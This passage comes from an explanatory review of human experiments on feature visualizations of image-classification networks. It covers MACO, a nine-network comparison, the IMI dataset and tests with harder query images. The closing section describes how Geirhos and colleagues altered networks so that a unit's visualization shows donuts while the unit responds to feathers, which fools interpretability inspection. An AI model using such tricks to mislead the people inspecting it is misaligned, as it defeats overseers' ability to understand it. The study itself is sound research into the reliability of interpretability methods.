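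The units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for one of ImageNet's named classes. The study used 19 classes, including peacock, llama, cowboy boot, hot dog and broccoli, with three photographs for each. Each participant judged every class once per network, with a different photograph each time, for a total of 57 trials.

Fel and colleagues ran a pilot with 42 people, using the 2021 placement rule. Participants without visualizations were right 83% of the time, because the less damaging square often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers kept the most damaging square but moved the other onto an object of a different class, or onto a different part of the same object. Participants then had to decide which object or part mattered.

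The analysis excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which on 57 trials means 21 or fewer correct answers. About 3% of people who only guess would score that low, or about 6 of the 191. Most of the 17 therefore probably misunderstood the task or were misled by something in the images. If one kind of visualization misled people more often than the others, excluding those people would make it look better than it is.

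Fel and colleagues analysed the remaining 174 participants with a regression on the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, that accounts for variation between people and between classes. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The table below converts the differences in log-odds into percentages for a person who would be right 60% of the time without visualizations. The 60% is only illustrative and comes from the 2021 study.

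| Visualization | Log-odds above no visualization | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if the baseline were 60% | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% | no |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% | p < 0.0001 |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% | p < 0.0001 |

MACO also did better than the older method in direct comparisons, both with the mask (a difference of 0.43, p = 0.005) and without it (0.66, p < 0.0001). People did slightly better without the mask, but the difference was not significant.

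Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models. Their further conclusion that the older method does not is too strong. The older method's estimated gain of 0.26 is about twice the standard error of the study's other comparisons (0.13), though it was not significant after correction for testing several pairs. In the 2021 study, the rise from 60% to 67% or 68% was a significant gain of 0.30 to 0.35 on the same scale. The two regressions differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but they are consistent with the older method giving the same small benefit in both studies.

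People found the vision transformer harder to predict than ResNet50 (a difference of 0.49, p < 0.0001) and VGG16 (0.35, p < 0.0001). ResNet50 was slightly easier to predict than VGG16 (p = 0.056) despite having many more layers, so depth alone does not explain the order. These differences are averages over all four groups, including the one without visualizations. The vision transformer may be harder partly because the regions it depends on are less obvious to people looking at the photographs.

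The researchers also checked whether the benefit of each visualization differed between networks. A statistical model that allowed for such differences fitted about as well as a simpler one that didn't, and they chose the simpler one. The study therefore gives little reason to think that MACO's advantage is larger for newer networks than for older ones, even though MACO was made for the newer ones.

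### Named classes and intermediate units

The pilot suggests that output units are much easier. Under the same placement rule, people without visualizations were right 83% of the time for output units and 60% for GoogLeNet's intermediate units. The networks and photographs also differed, but the type of unit could plausibly explain a gap this large. An output unit for llamas responds to llamas, and most people who see a photograph of a llama will assume that the llama matters. An intermediate unit might respond to a texture or curve somewhere on the llama, or to a feature that has no name.

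If the squares cover a llama in one copy and a fence in the other, the synthetic image only has to be recognizable as a llama. Participants can then answer from their own knowledge, and the single word "llama" might work just as well. Only the trials with both squares on the same object require people to know which part the network uses. MACO's success therefore shows that people can recognize its images, and perhaps something about the features behind each class, but applying the result to intermediate units would require a new test.

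The two studies' accuracies should not be compared directly, because the studies used different units, networks and numbers of references. Most importantly, they used different rules for placing the second square, which changes the baseline. Comparing gains over the no-reference condition within each study is safer, but a gain on a named class is not equivalent to a gain on an unnamed texture.

The MACO study also had no group that saw photographs as references, so it shows that MACO's images explain a unit better than the older synthetic images or no reference images, but not whether they explain it better than natural exemplars. Researchers have continued to use MACO, including in a 2026 study with human participants.

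In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) questions whether the experiment should test single units, because they can be polysemantic. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, for example, its references may show cats while the decisive part of the query photograph is a car. This concern applies more to the intermediate units tested in 2021 than to output units, because training ties each output unit to one class. Fel suggests repeating the experiment with directions that each combine many units and correspond to one concept.

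In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Participants saw a visualization of a feature and maps of the important image regions, then predicted where the feature would activate in a new image. Across a range of vision transformers, people found the features of models trained with labels easier to predict than those of self-supervised and foundation models.

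## The same test on nine networks

The earlier experiments on intermediate units tested only GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by 2023. Newer networks were much larger and classified photographs more accurately, but nobody had compared how well people understood their units. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two extreme photographs on nine networks.

They had some reason to expect scale to help. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. Larger networks also have more units, so they may have less need for superposition (storing several features in overlapping sets of units). Each unit should then respond to fewer unrelated things.

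### Nine networks and 84 units from each

| Network | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | the oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) |
| ResNet-50 | a standard convolutional network, and the basis for three variants |
| WideResNet-50 | more channels per layer |
| DenseNet-201 | many more layers |
| Robust ResNet-50 | training against adversarial changes, which are small changes to pixels designed to cause errors |
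| Clip ResNet-50 | training on 400 million captioned images instead of about one million labelled ones |
| ViT-B | a vision transformer |
| Clip ViT-B | a vision transformer trained on the 400 million captioned images |
| ConvNeXt-B | a recent convolutional network with 89 million parameters |

For each network, the researchers chose 84 units, each time drawing a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. Later layers of convolutional networks usually contain more units, so they would have dominated a sample drawn from all units together. If one layer has 64 channels and another has 2,048, drawing by layer makes a channel in the smaller layer 32 times as likely to be chosen as a channel in the larger one. The network averages therefore describe a typical layer better than a typical unit.

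In most of the convolutional networks, the draw included convolution layers, normalization layers (which rescale the values they receive) and the outputs of larger blocks, but not the very first convolution layers, whose filters people can inspect directly. For GoogLeNet, the researchers used only the last layers of each Inception module, as in the earlier experiments. For the vision transformers, they used only the feedforward layers, which process each patch of the image separately.

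The photographs came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images. For each unit, the researchers used the 180 most activating photographs as natural references and the next 20 as query images, and made a matching selection from the bottom of the ranking. The strongly activating query images were therefore in the top 0.02% of the dataset, even more extreme than the photographs in the first experiment. This gave the researchers enough images for 20 trials per unit, each with nine references spread evenly over the 180. They used ten of the trials and kept the rest for a later experiment.

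### Choosing the number of units and people

The group chose the size of the experiment using a pilot study with the first authors and other lab members. In the pilot, average accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50, a difference the group also considered large enough to matter in practice. The standard deviation between units was 15 points, so the difference was 0.10/0.15 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations.

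The researchers then calculated how many units they would need for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of this size. They assumed a test based on ranks, because accuracies between 50% and 100% are unlikely to follow a bell curve, and a significance level of 1%, corrected for up to five comparisons. The answer was 86 units per network. With 30 answers per unit and 40 main trials per person, this would have required 64.5 people, so they reduced the number of units slightly:

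$$\frac{84 \times 30}{40} = 63.$$

Each combination of network and kind of reference had 63 participants, all recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant completed at least five practice trials and then 40 main trials, each about a different unit, mixed with five easy trials to check attention. The researchers kept the session short because they expected people to lose focus or start guessing in tasks of 100 trials or more. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could keep learning during the main trials.

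Only experienced workers could take part. They had to live in one of six mainly English-speaking countries and have at least 2,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of 99% or more. The researchers then excluded anyone who:

- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials,
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions,
- got more than one of the five attention checks wrong,
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500, or
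- chose the same position, upper or lower, in more than 90% of trials.

Recruitment continued until 63 people in each group had passed. The results therefore describe attentive people who had understood the task. The practice trials used the same kind of reference as the main trials, so they may have screened out some people who found synthetic images especially hard to read. If so, the study slightly overstates how well people do with synthetic images.

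### Tuning the synthetic images for each unit

Researchers had developed the standard visualization method mainly on GoogLeNet, and its settings for the number of optimization steps and the weight of the diversity term worked poorly on other networks. The first authors judged which values worked best, and these depended on the network and the layer, and sometimes differed between two units in the same layer. Fixed settings would have favoured some networks over others, so Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a procedure that chooses both settings separately for each unit.

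The number of steps depends on the gradient, which usually shrinks as the image approaches an optimum. The program takes at least 2,500 steps and stops when the average size of the gradient over a long sliding window is larger than in the previous window. Such an increase suggests that further steps will bring little progress.

To set the diversity weight $w$, the program first makes images without the diversity term and checks that they activate the unit more strongly than any photograph in the dataset $D$. It then looks for the largest weight at which this level of activation is still possible:

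$$w^* = \max\Big\{\,w : a(x_w) \ge \max_{x \in D} a(x)\Big\},$$

where $x_w$ is an image made with weight $w$. The search starts at a weight of 1 and multiplies it by 10 until the images become too weak. Suppose that 100 still works and 1,000 does not. The program then tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the range that contains the limit, and repeats this for six steps in total, which narrows the range from 900 to about 14. It uses the highest weight that worked. A single batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on one graphics processor, mostly depending on how many channels the layer had.

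This procedure makes the images comparable in how strongly they activate their units, but not necessarily in how easy they are to read. Choosing the largest diversity weight that the activation limit allows gives the viewer as much variety as possible, but it may also add more of the irrelevant details that the diversity term is known to produce. The researchers did not revisit every other choice in the method, so GoogLeNet may still have had some advantage.

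Zimmermann and colleagues left both vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because there was no generally accepted way to visualize their units. The standard method produced incoherent images. Ghiasi and colleagues had published an adaptation whose images looked intelligible, but one step adds a large amount of noise to the image. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this effectively a random search for activating images, and reducing or removing the noise made the images unintelligible again. The comparison between synthetic and natural references therefore covers only the seven convolutional networks.

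### Accuracy in each network

With natural references, people chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every network, according to Zimmermann and colleagues' project page. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* gives exact figures for two of the networks, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B, but argues that raw accuracies are not comparable between networks because their baselines differ. The nine-network study had no group without references and compared accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

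People were less accurate with synthetic references than with photographs in all seven networks, so the advantage of photographs in the first experiment was not limited to GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues plot the network averages without listing them, and the averages lie between roughly 55% and 75%. On the knowing-or-guessing model, this means that people knew the answer in roughly 10% to 50% of trials, compared with 60% at an accuracy of 80%.

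Most differences between networks were not significant with either kind of reference. This is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem, because the researchers compared every pair of networks. That makes 36 comparisons for natural references and 21 for synthetic ones, whereas the power calculation had allowed for five. If scores vary by 15 points between units, the standard error of the difference between two networks is

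$$0.15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{84}} \approx 0.023.$$

Two networks would have to differ by roughly 7 points to count as significantly different at the strictest step of a correction for 36 comparisons. The study would usually have detected a 10-point difference but could easily have missed a 5-point one.

The study found no evidence that larger networks or more training data make units easier to understand. ConvNeXt and ViT even had lower averages than GoogLeNet. The project page makes a stronger claim, that GoogLeNet is more interpretable than all eight newer networks. This is less certain, because many of the differences are small and the GoogLeNet units came only from the ends of modules, while those of the other convolutional networks came from many kinds of layer. But a later ranking supports the claim. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann,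 Klindt and Brendel applied a computed score to nearly all units of 835 networks, and GoogLeNet ranked first.

### Robust training and classification accuracy

Results were similar across the networks, with robust ResNet-50 the main exception. People did substantially better with its synthetic images than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and significantly better than with those from every other network except GoogLeNet.

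The researchers included Robust ResNet-50 because earlier work suggested that robust training improves feature visualizations. This training makes the network less sensitive to the fine-grained noise that the standard method suppresses with random shifts and rotations, so the optimization has to rely more on shapes and textures that people can see. The improvement suggests that noise accounts for part of the difficulty people have with synthetic images. Noise can't account for all of the difficulty, because people did far better with photographs on this network too.

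The nine networks classify between about 60% and 85% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. People's accuracy on the units declined as the network's classification accuracy rose when the references were synthetic, but showed no relation to it when they were natural. Results were similar when the researchers used a separate benchmark to rank the networks by how closely their decisions resemble people's.

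The evidence for the decline comes from only seven networks, and the two with the highest scores had special advantages. Researchers developed the method on GoogLeNet, and Robust ResNet-50 was trained in a way that reduces noise in the images. The trend may therefore depend more on how well the visualization method suits a network than on how well the network classifies. For natural references, the 2024 analysis of 835 networks did find a decline in the computed score. Nine networks were probably too few to reveal it.

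### Differences between units in the same network

Units within one network differed much more than the network averages did. If these differences came only from the units themselves, a unit that people understand well from photographs should also be easy to understand from synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by computing Spearman's rank correlation between units' scores from photographs and their scores from synthetic images. They also averaged the scores from photographs within each layer and checked whether these averages rise or fall with depth.

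| Network | Natural score and synthetic score | Natural score and depth of layer |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.37 (p < 0.001) | 0.28 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.27 (p < 0.05) | 0.09 |
| Clip ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.39 (p < 0.01) |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.46 (p < 0.001) | −0.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.31 (p < 0.01) | −0.09 |
| ViT-B | not tested | 0.26 |
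| Clip ViT-B | not tested | 0.64 (p < 0.001) |

Correlations without a p-value are not significant. The correlations between natural and synthetic scores are moderate at best, but they understate the true relation because each score comes from only about 30 answers. If we assume average accuracies of 80% and 65% and a spread of 15 points between units, the highest correlation we could expect is about 0.7. Against that limit, the 0.46 for WideResNet-50 indicates a fairly close relation. The 0.11 for ResNet-50 still indicates hardly any, so in that network a unit's score with photographs barely predicts how well people would do with its synthetic images.

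Depth had a clear effect only in the two Clip networks, which were trained on captioned images. People understood their later layers better. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets might help the later layers at the expense of the early ones. But the Clip networks also learned a different task, matching images with captions, so the size of the dataset may not be the cause.

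### Confidence and correctness

Participants rated their confidence on the same three-point scale as in the first experiment, and Zimmermann and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers given the lowest and highest ratings.

With natural references, confident answers were more often correct in almost all networks. With synthetic references, this was true of two networks at most, so participants mostly could not tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. They did notice in general that natural references were easier to use, since they gave higher ratings with them in every network.

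The lack of a clear link between confidence and accuracy on the synthetic images suggests that people often saw a convincing but wrong pattern, or chose correctly because of a faint resemblance they did not trust. If they had fully understood some images, guessed on the rest and known which was which, as the knowing-or-guessing model assumes, nearly all their confident answers and about half their unconfident ones would have been right. Differences in how people use a three-point scale may have hidden some of the link, but they also affect the ratings for photographs.

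A researcher who inspects hundreds of units might rely only on the feature visualizations that seem clear. That works only if people are more often right about images that seem clear to them, and for most of these networks the participants' ratings show little evidence of this. Researchers with long experience of such images may judge them better than online workers with a few minutes of practice, but the study did not test experts.

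### The released dataset

The researchers published the answers in a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), which also includes answers from further trials with less extreme query images. It was the first collection of such measurements to cover several networks and more than one kind of explanation. It contains 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 units, along with the query images and references they saw. Each response records the person's choice, confidence rating and reaction time.

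Of these responses, 76,000 passed all the checks and form the main dataset. The other 57,310, or 43%, are in a separate file for development and debugging. The researchers rejected 10,570 of these only because the same worker had taken part before. An earlier release, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), had over 120,000 responses, of which over 69,000 passed.

IMI is mainly meant to help researchers replace human tests with computed ones. The whole experiment cost about $12,000, mostly in payments to participants. GoogLeNet is one of the smallest networks in the study, but testing all of its roughly seven thousand units the same way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. If a program could estimate how well people would do on a unit, researchers could evaluate whole networks, and perhaps train networks to be easier to understand. Researchers fitted the 2024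 computed score to a small part of IMI and checked it against the rest.

Zimmermann and colleagues tried two simple predictors computed from a unit's activations. The first was contrast within the grid of activations, on the theory that people can more easily spot a feature that occurs in one place. Its correlations with natural scores in the seven convolutional networks were between −0.24 and 0.14, so it was of little use.

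The second was sparseness, because a unit that responds to few images might respond to something specific and recognizable. The researchers measured it both as the share of values in the grid that are zero or negative and as the share of photographs for which every value is. They found no strong relation with either measure. That seems slightly too negative for the second measure, which correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with natural scores in DenseNet-201, Robust ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50 (p ≤ 0.01 in each). In the other six networks the correlations were between −0.10 and 0.19 and not significant, so sparseness could not serve as a general substitute for asking people.

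## Accuracy with easy, medium and hard query images

High accuracy on extreme query images doesn't show how well people understand a unit's response to more ordinary photographs, so Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme query images on two of their nine networks. They called the original version easy and added three harder levels.

### Milder photographs, same references

The two networks were ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50. The reference images still came from the very ends of the ranking at every level.

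At the medium level, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, meaning about 99% of photographs activate the unit less. The weakly activating photograph came from the 1st percentile. The hard level used the 95th and 5th percentiles, and the very hard level used the 85th and 15th. Participants did the same task as before, and the researchers again aimed for 63 accepted people per group.

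If a unit responds to feathers, its references might show close-ups of them at all four levels. In an easy trial, the correct photograph would probably be another close-up. In a hard trial, it might show a distant bird, or a fern whose leaves slightly resemble feathers, and the participant would have to judge that it still activates the unit more than the other photograph does.

### How large the steps are

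The easy query images came from ranks 181 to 200, counting from each end of the ranking of 1.28 million training photographs. The medium and hard images were much further from both ends.

| Level | Percentiles of the two photographs | Approximate rank of the correct one | Odds that two random photographs lie at least this far out, at opposite ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.985th and 0.015th | 190 | 1 in 20 million |
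| Medium | 99th and 1st | 12,800 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Hard | 95th and 5th | 64,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Very hard | 85th and 15th | 192,000 | 1 in 22 |

Zimmermann and colleagues describe the step from easy to medium as a small change that makes the task only slightly more difficult. The last column supports this description in one respect, because a medium pair is still far more extreme than almost any pair drawn at random, and even the very hard pairs are unusual. The first step is also the smallest in percentile points, at about 1 point compared with 4 and 10 for the next two.

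Measured by rank, the largest step in difficulty is from easy to medium. The correct photograph is about 67 times further down the ranking in medium than in easy, 5 times further in hard than in medium, and 3 times further in very hard than in hard. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,280 training photographs each, so the 99th percentile is at about rank 12,800, which is as many photographs as ten classes contain. If a unit responded to a single class and ranked every photograph of it above all others, the references would all show that class, but the correct answer at the 99th percentile would have to show something else.

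Participants need to see some difference between the two photographs, which presumably depends more on their difference in activation than on their rank. How quickly the difference in activation shrinks as the task gets harder depends on the shape of the distribution. If activations follow a bell curve, the easy photographs lie about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean on either side and the medium ones about 2.3, so the difference shrinks by 36%. It loses another 19% of its original size between medium and hard, and 17% between hard and very hard.

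Many distributions have longer tails than a bell curve. If the tails fell off exponentially on both sides, the difference in activation between the photographs would shrink by 52% from easy to medium. With either shape, this step reduces the difference more than either later step does, so "slight" is a poor description of it.

### Accuracy at each level

People's accuracy fell from easy to medium query images, and again from medium to hard. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the drop from easy to medium as drastic, and conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited. They plot the averages for the harder levels but don't list the numbers, so most entries in the table are in words.

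| Level | ResNet-50, photographs | Clip ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83% | about 80% | well below photographs |
| Medium (99th) | much lower | much lower | not tested |
| Hard (95th) | lower again | lower again | close to 50% |
| Very hard (85th) | lowest | lowest | not tested |

Zimmermann and colleagues tested synthetic images at only one level beyond easy, the 95th percentile, because the easy scores were already fairly low. Accuracy at the 95th percentile was close to the guessing level. This result is easy to assign to the wrong level because the level names changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, the researchers called the 95th percentile medium and the 85th hard, and wrote that they had tested synthetic images at medium but not at hard. They later added the 99th percentile and renamed the 95th "hard", which is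 how the revised figure labels the result, but they kept the sentence about not testing synthetic images at hard.

The size of the released dataset fits this reading. The number of accepted answers grew by at most 7,000 between the July 2023 release of *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* and the later version. Each new group of 63 people with 40 main trials adds at least 2,520 answers. The two groups that judged medium photographs account for 5,040 of the increase, and a third would have brought it to at least 7,560. So the study very probably has no result for synthetic images at the 99th percentile, and it doesn't show whether people would do better than chance there.

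Accuracy that is "close to chance" could still be slightly above it. If scores vary by 15 points between units, as they did in the pilot study, an average over 80 units has a margin of error of about 3 points. A true accuracy of 53% would therefore be hard to distinguish from guessing, though under the knowing-or-guessing model it would mean that people knew the answer in 6% of trials. The guessing level may also be the wrong baseline. In a control trial in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people reached 60% on ResNet-50 units with uninformative strong references, although that trial used extreme query images.

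The comparison between levels has a flaw that the researchers report themselves. They meant to use the same 80 units throughout, but through an oversight only 63 were the same at all levels. Some of the difference between two levels could therefore come from the units. It is unlikely to be much. Replacing 17 of 80 units with others drawn at random would typically shift the average by

$$\frac{17}{80}\times 0.15\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{17}} \approx 0.011,$$

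or about 1 point. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 63 shared units and again found that accuracy declined rapidly as the task became harder.

The first experiment provides weak evidence that accuracy stays high until somewhere near the top 1%. Because of the bug in its code, the strongly activating query images came from around the top 0.2%. This is equivalent to a rank of about 2,600 in the training set, well past the easy images but short of the medium ones. People still chose correctly in over 90% of trials with photographs. The evidence is weak because the experiment used a different network, the participants worked in a laboratory, and the weakly activating photograph still came from the extreme end.

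### How much of the drop to expect

Milder photographs are closer to each other in how strongly they activate the unit, and any imprecise judgement is wrong more often when the difference is smaller. A lower score on them therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people understand the unit's behaviour only at the extremes.

A standard model from the study of perception gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that the participant senses how much better one photograph fits the references than the other. On average, this impression is proportional to the true difference in activation $\Delta$, but it contains a random error of constant size. The participant chooses whichever photograph seems to fit better. Then

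$$p = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{easy}})\,\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\text{easy}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. In this model the participant understands the unit equally well over its whole range, and only the gap between the photographs changes. With an easy accuracy of 83%, as for ResNet-50 with photographs, it gives the following predictions.

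| Level | Remaining gap, bell curve | Predicted accuracy | Remaining gap, exponential tails | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| Medium | 64% | 73% | 48% | 68% |
| Hard | 45% | 67% | 28% | 61% |
| Very hard | 29% | 61% | 15% | 56% |

So even a person whose understanding extends smoothly to ordinary photographs should lose 10 to 15 points between easy and medium. Only a larger drop would suggest that the references suddenly stop being informative, although even this one would look drastic on a graph. The released answers identify the unit and the images in each trial, so a researcher could replace the two assumed shapes with each unit's real activations and make this comparison properly.

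The same model makes the near-chance accuracy with synthetic images less surprising. If people started at 65% on the easy task, the middle of the range for the seven convolutional networks, they should reach only 54% to 57% at the 95th percentile, which is roughly what was found. The result is therefore little evidence that synthetic images fail in some special way on photographs that activate the unit less strongly. In practice, though, they gave people almost no help with photographs that still activate the unit more than 95% of the dataset does.

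### Which units drop most

For almost every unit, people did best on the easy task and worst on the hard one, but the size of the drop varied widely. Zimmermann and colleagues found no strong correlation between a unit's easy score and the size of its drop. In the first version of the paper, they reported no correlation at all. They conclude that a unit people understand well in the easy task won't necessarily remain well understood in a harder one.

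The finding matters for anyone who uses an easy test to pick out trustworthy units. But each unit has only about 30 answers per level, and noise alone would produce much of the pattern. Imagine that every unit truly loses exactly 20 points, from an average of 80% to an average of 60%. The measured drops would still differ, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{30}+\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{30}} \approx 0.115.$$

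Although the true drop is the same for every unit, about a third of the units would appear to lose less than 8.5 points or more than 31.5. On a graph, accuracy would seem to fall steeply for some units and hardly at all for others.

Noise also affects the correlation between easy score and drop. A unit whose easy score is high partly through luck will usually have less luck in the next test, so its drop will seem larger than it really is. In the imagined case, with a spread of 15 points in the easy scores, this regression to the mean would produce a correlation of about 0.3, even though the true drop doesn't depend on the easy score.

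Regression to the mean has a modest effect on a single unit. If the average is 80%, a unit that scores 95% has an expected true accuracy of about 91%, so this effect explains about 4 points of its later fall. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated by simulation that noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor's correlation with them to about 0.82. This implies that about a third of the variation in these scores is noise, somewhat more than assumed here, which would raise the 4 points to about 5. Regression to the mean can't explain the drop in the averages, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 80 units.

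The 50% guessing level also tends to make units with high easy scores lose more points. A unit with an easy score of 60% can lose only about 10 points before people are guessing, while a unit at 95% can lose 45. If milder photographs halved each unit's accuracy above 50%, the units with the highest easy scores would lose by far the most points.

Both effects should make high-scoring units drop further, yet Zimmermann and colleagues found no strong correlation. High-scoring units could have a real advantage that offsets these effects and brings the correlation back towards zero. Suppose one unit falls from 95% to 75% and another from 75% to 55%. Both lose 20 points, so the first unit's higher easy score did not come with a smaller drop, which is what the researchers tested for. But the first unit is still 20 points ahead, and it kept more than half of its accuracy above guessing, while the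 second kept only a fifth.

A unit's score with easy query images therefore probably helps predict which units people will understand best in a harder test. It doesn't predict their accuracy well, because a unit at 95% could fall to 85% or to 60%. With roughly 63 units shared between the levels, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.25, which is too wide to distinguish a weak relation from none. Collecting more answers per unit would help more than a new design, because most of the uncertainty is in the individual scores.

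### Whether milder photographs test the same behaviour

Zimmermann and colleagues ask whether the harder levels are fair. A unit might respond to one kind of thing when its activation is extreme and to another when its activation is high but not extreme. Participants would then see references for the first kind but query images for the second, so they could understand the references perfectly and still have no way to choose between the query images.

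They argue that such a switch should show up in the distribution of activations, because a small group of photographs that activated the unit for a different reason should form a separate peak at the end. They plotted the distributions for 15 randomly chosen units, and each had a single peak with smoothly tapering tails. They therefore expect the milder and the extreme photographs to activate a unit for similar reasons.

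The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder trials used ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50. The plots may also be too coarse to show a separate group of photographs at the top. The natural references come from the top 180 photographs, or 0.014% of the dataset, and even a separate group several times that size would be almost invisible in a plot of all activations.

A more basic problem is that two groups of photographs can have different themes and still form one peak in the distribution of activations. If the activations in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the combined distribution has a single peak whenever the two means are no more than two standard deviations apart, whatever the relative sizes of the groups.

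In an invented example, 2% of photographs contain feathers, which raise a unit's activation by two standard deviations on average. In the other 98%, the activation varies with colour, texture, background and other properties. The distribution of activations has one peak and a smooth tail. A person who has learned from the references that the unit responds to feathers will recognize them wherever they appear, and will guess when neither photograph has any. The table gives the results for this unit.

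| Level | Correct photographs that contain feathers | Accuracy of someone who always recognizes feathers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% |
| Medium | 33% | 67% |
| Hard | 9% | 54% |
| Very hard | 2% | 51% |

In this example, accuracy falls sharply from easy to medium and is close to chance at hard, even though the person understands the main feature perfectly. This happens because the feature is missing from most of the correct photographs. Real units may behave quite differently, but the example shows that a single peak can't rule out the objection. Such cases are more plausible because many faint matches can raise a channel's average as much as one clear match.

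This makes the harder test unfair for some claims but not for others. Researchers often give a unit a short label, such as "feather detector", after looking at the images that activate it most strongly. For the invented unit, the label accurately describes the top-ranked images but explains little about why one ordinary photograph activates the unit more than another. The medium and hard trials fairly test whether the label predicts the unit's behaviour in general, and they show that it doesn't. But a low score on these trials doesn't show that people can't read the images in front of them, because the images may not contain the information that the trial requires.

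To separate the two, researchers would need to know the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the same references, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure. Someone with access to the network could always be right by computing both activations, but that is a different task from inferring the answer from 18 example images. People who scored 58% at the 95th percentile would be using nearly all the available information if the best possible accuracy there were 60%, but missing most of it if the best were 95%. Researchers can find a lower limit on the best accuracy by scoring a computer program that compares the query images with the references, but a different program might score higher.

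A simpler control would be to take the reference images from the same percentile as the query images. If people did well with references from the 95th percentile, the problem would be using extreme images to explain moderate activations. If they still did poorly, the unit's moderate activations would probably have no theme that people can see. The study used only extreme reference images, so its results are compatible with both explanations.

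## Whether a correct answer shows what the unit responds to

Suppose that all the cows in a network's training photographs stand on grass, and that one unit responds to the grass but not to the cows. Its feature visualization might still show a realistic cow in a meadow. A participant who sees this image will probably choose the query photograph with a cow, and will usually be right because that photograph also contains grass. The answer is correct, but the participant has the wrong idea of what the unit responds to.

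The cow example comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who studied how far people can rely on feature visualizations. They did not test people, but their results limit what a correct answer can show.

### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They showed that this is possible by altering networks in two ways.

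For the first, they added a small circuit to GoogLeNet. It uses one unit that responds to donuts, with activation $d$, and one that responds to feathers, with activation $f$. A separate classifier outputs $z = 1$ if the input is a photograph and $z = 0$ if it is a synthetic image, finished or unfinished. A new unit combines the three values:

$$A = \max(0,\; d - kz) + \max(0,\; f + kz - k),$$

where $k$ is larger than either activation. With $d = 3$, $f = 7$ and $k = 100$, the new unit has an activation of 7 if the input is a photograph and 3 if it is synthetic. It therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a program searching for the image that activates it most will produce a donut. The researchers did this to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

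The second method needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added a term to each unit that stays at zero for photographs and dominates the unit's output at higher activations. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Nobody showed these images to participants, but reference images of donuts should not help people choose a photograph of feathers. A forced choice between photographs would therefore probably reveal the alteration, even though the network's accuracy and the clarity of the image would not.

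Natural exemplars can mislead too. Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024 that an altered network can have different top-ranked photographs while its feature visualizations stay the same. Geirhos and colleagues note that their own second method could do something similar if the added term became dominant at, say, the 95th percentile of activations. The easy test would not detect this, because its references and query images would both come from the altered top of the ranking. People could score highly without learning how the unit responds to the other 95% of photographs.

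Both alterations require access to the network and an intent to deceive. They show that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, but not that this happens in ordinary networks.

### Comparing the processing layer by layer

In the altered GoogLeNet, photographs and synthetic images activate the same unit along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar difference in the unaltered network, using units from the last layer, where each unit represents one class. They argue that if the synthetic image for the cat class explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

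Each image produces a list of activations in every layer. The researchers compared the lists for two images using Spearman's rank correlation, and averaged the results over three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class ($r_{\text{syn}}$). They then rescaled the last of these:

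$$s = \frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

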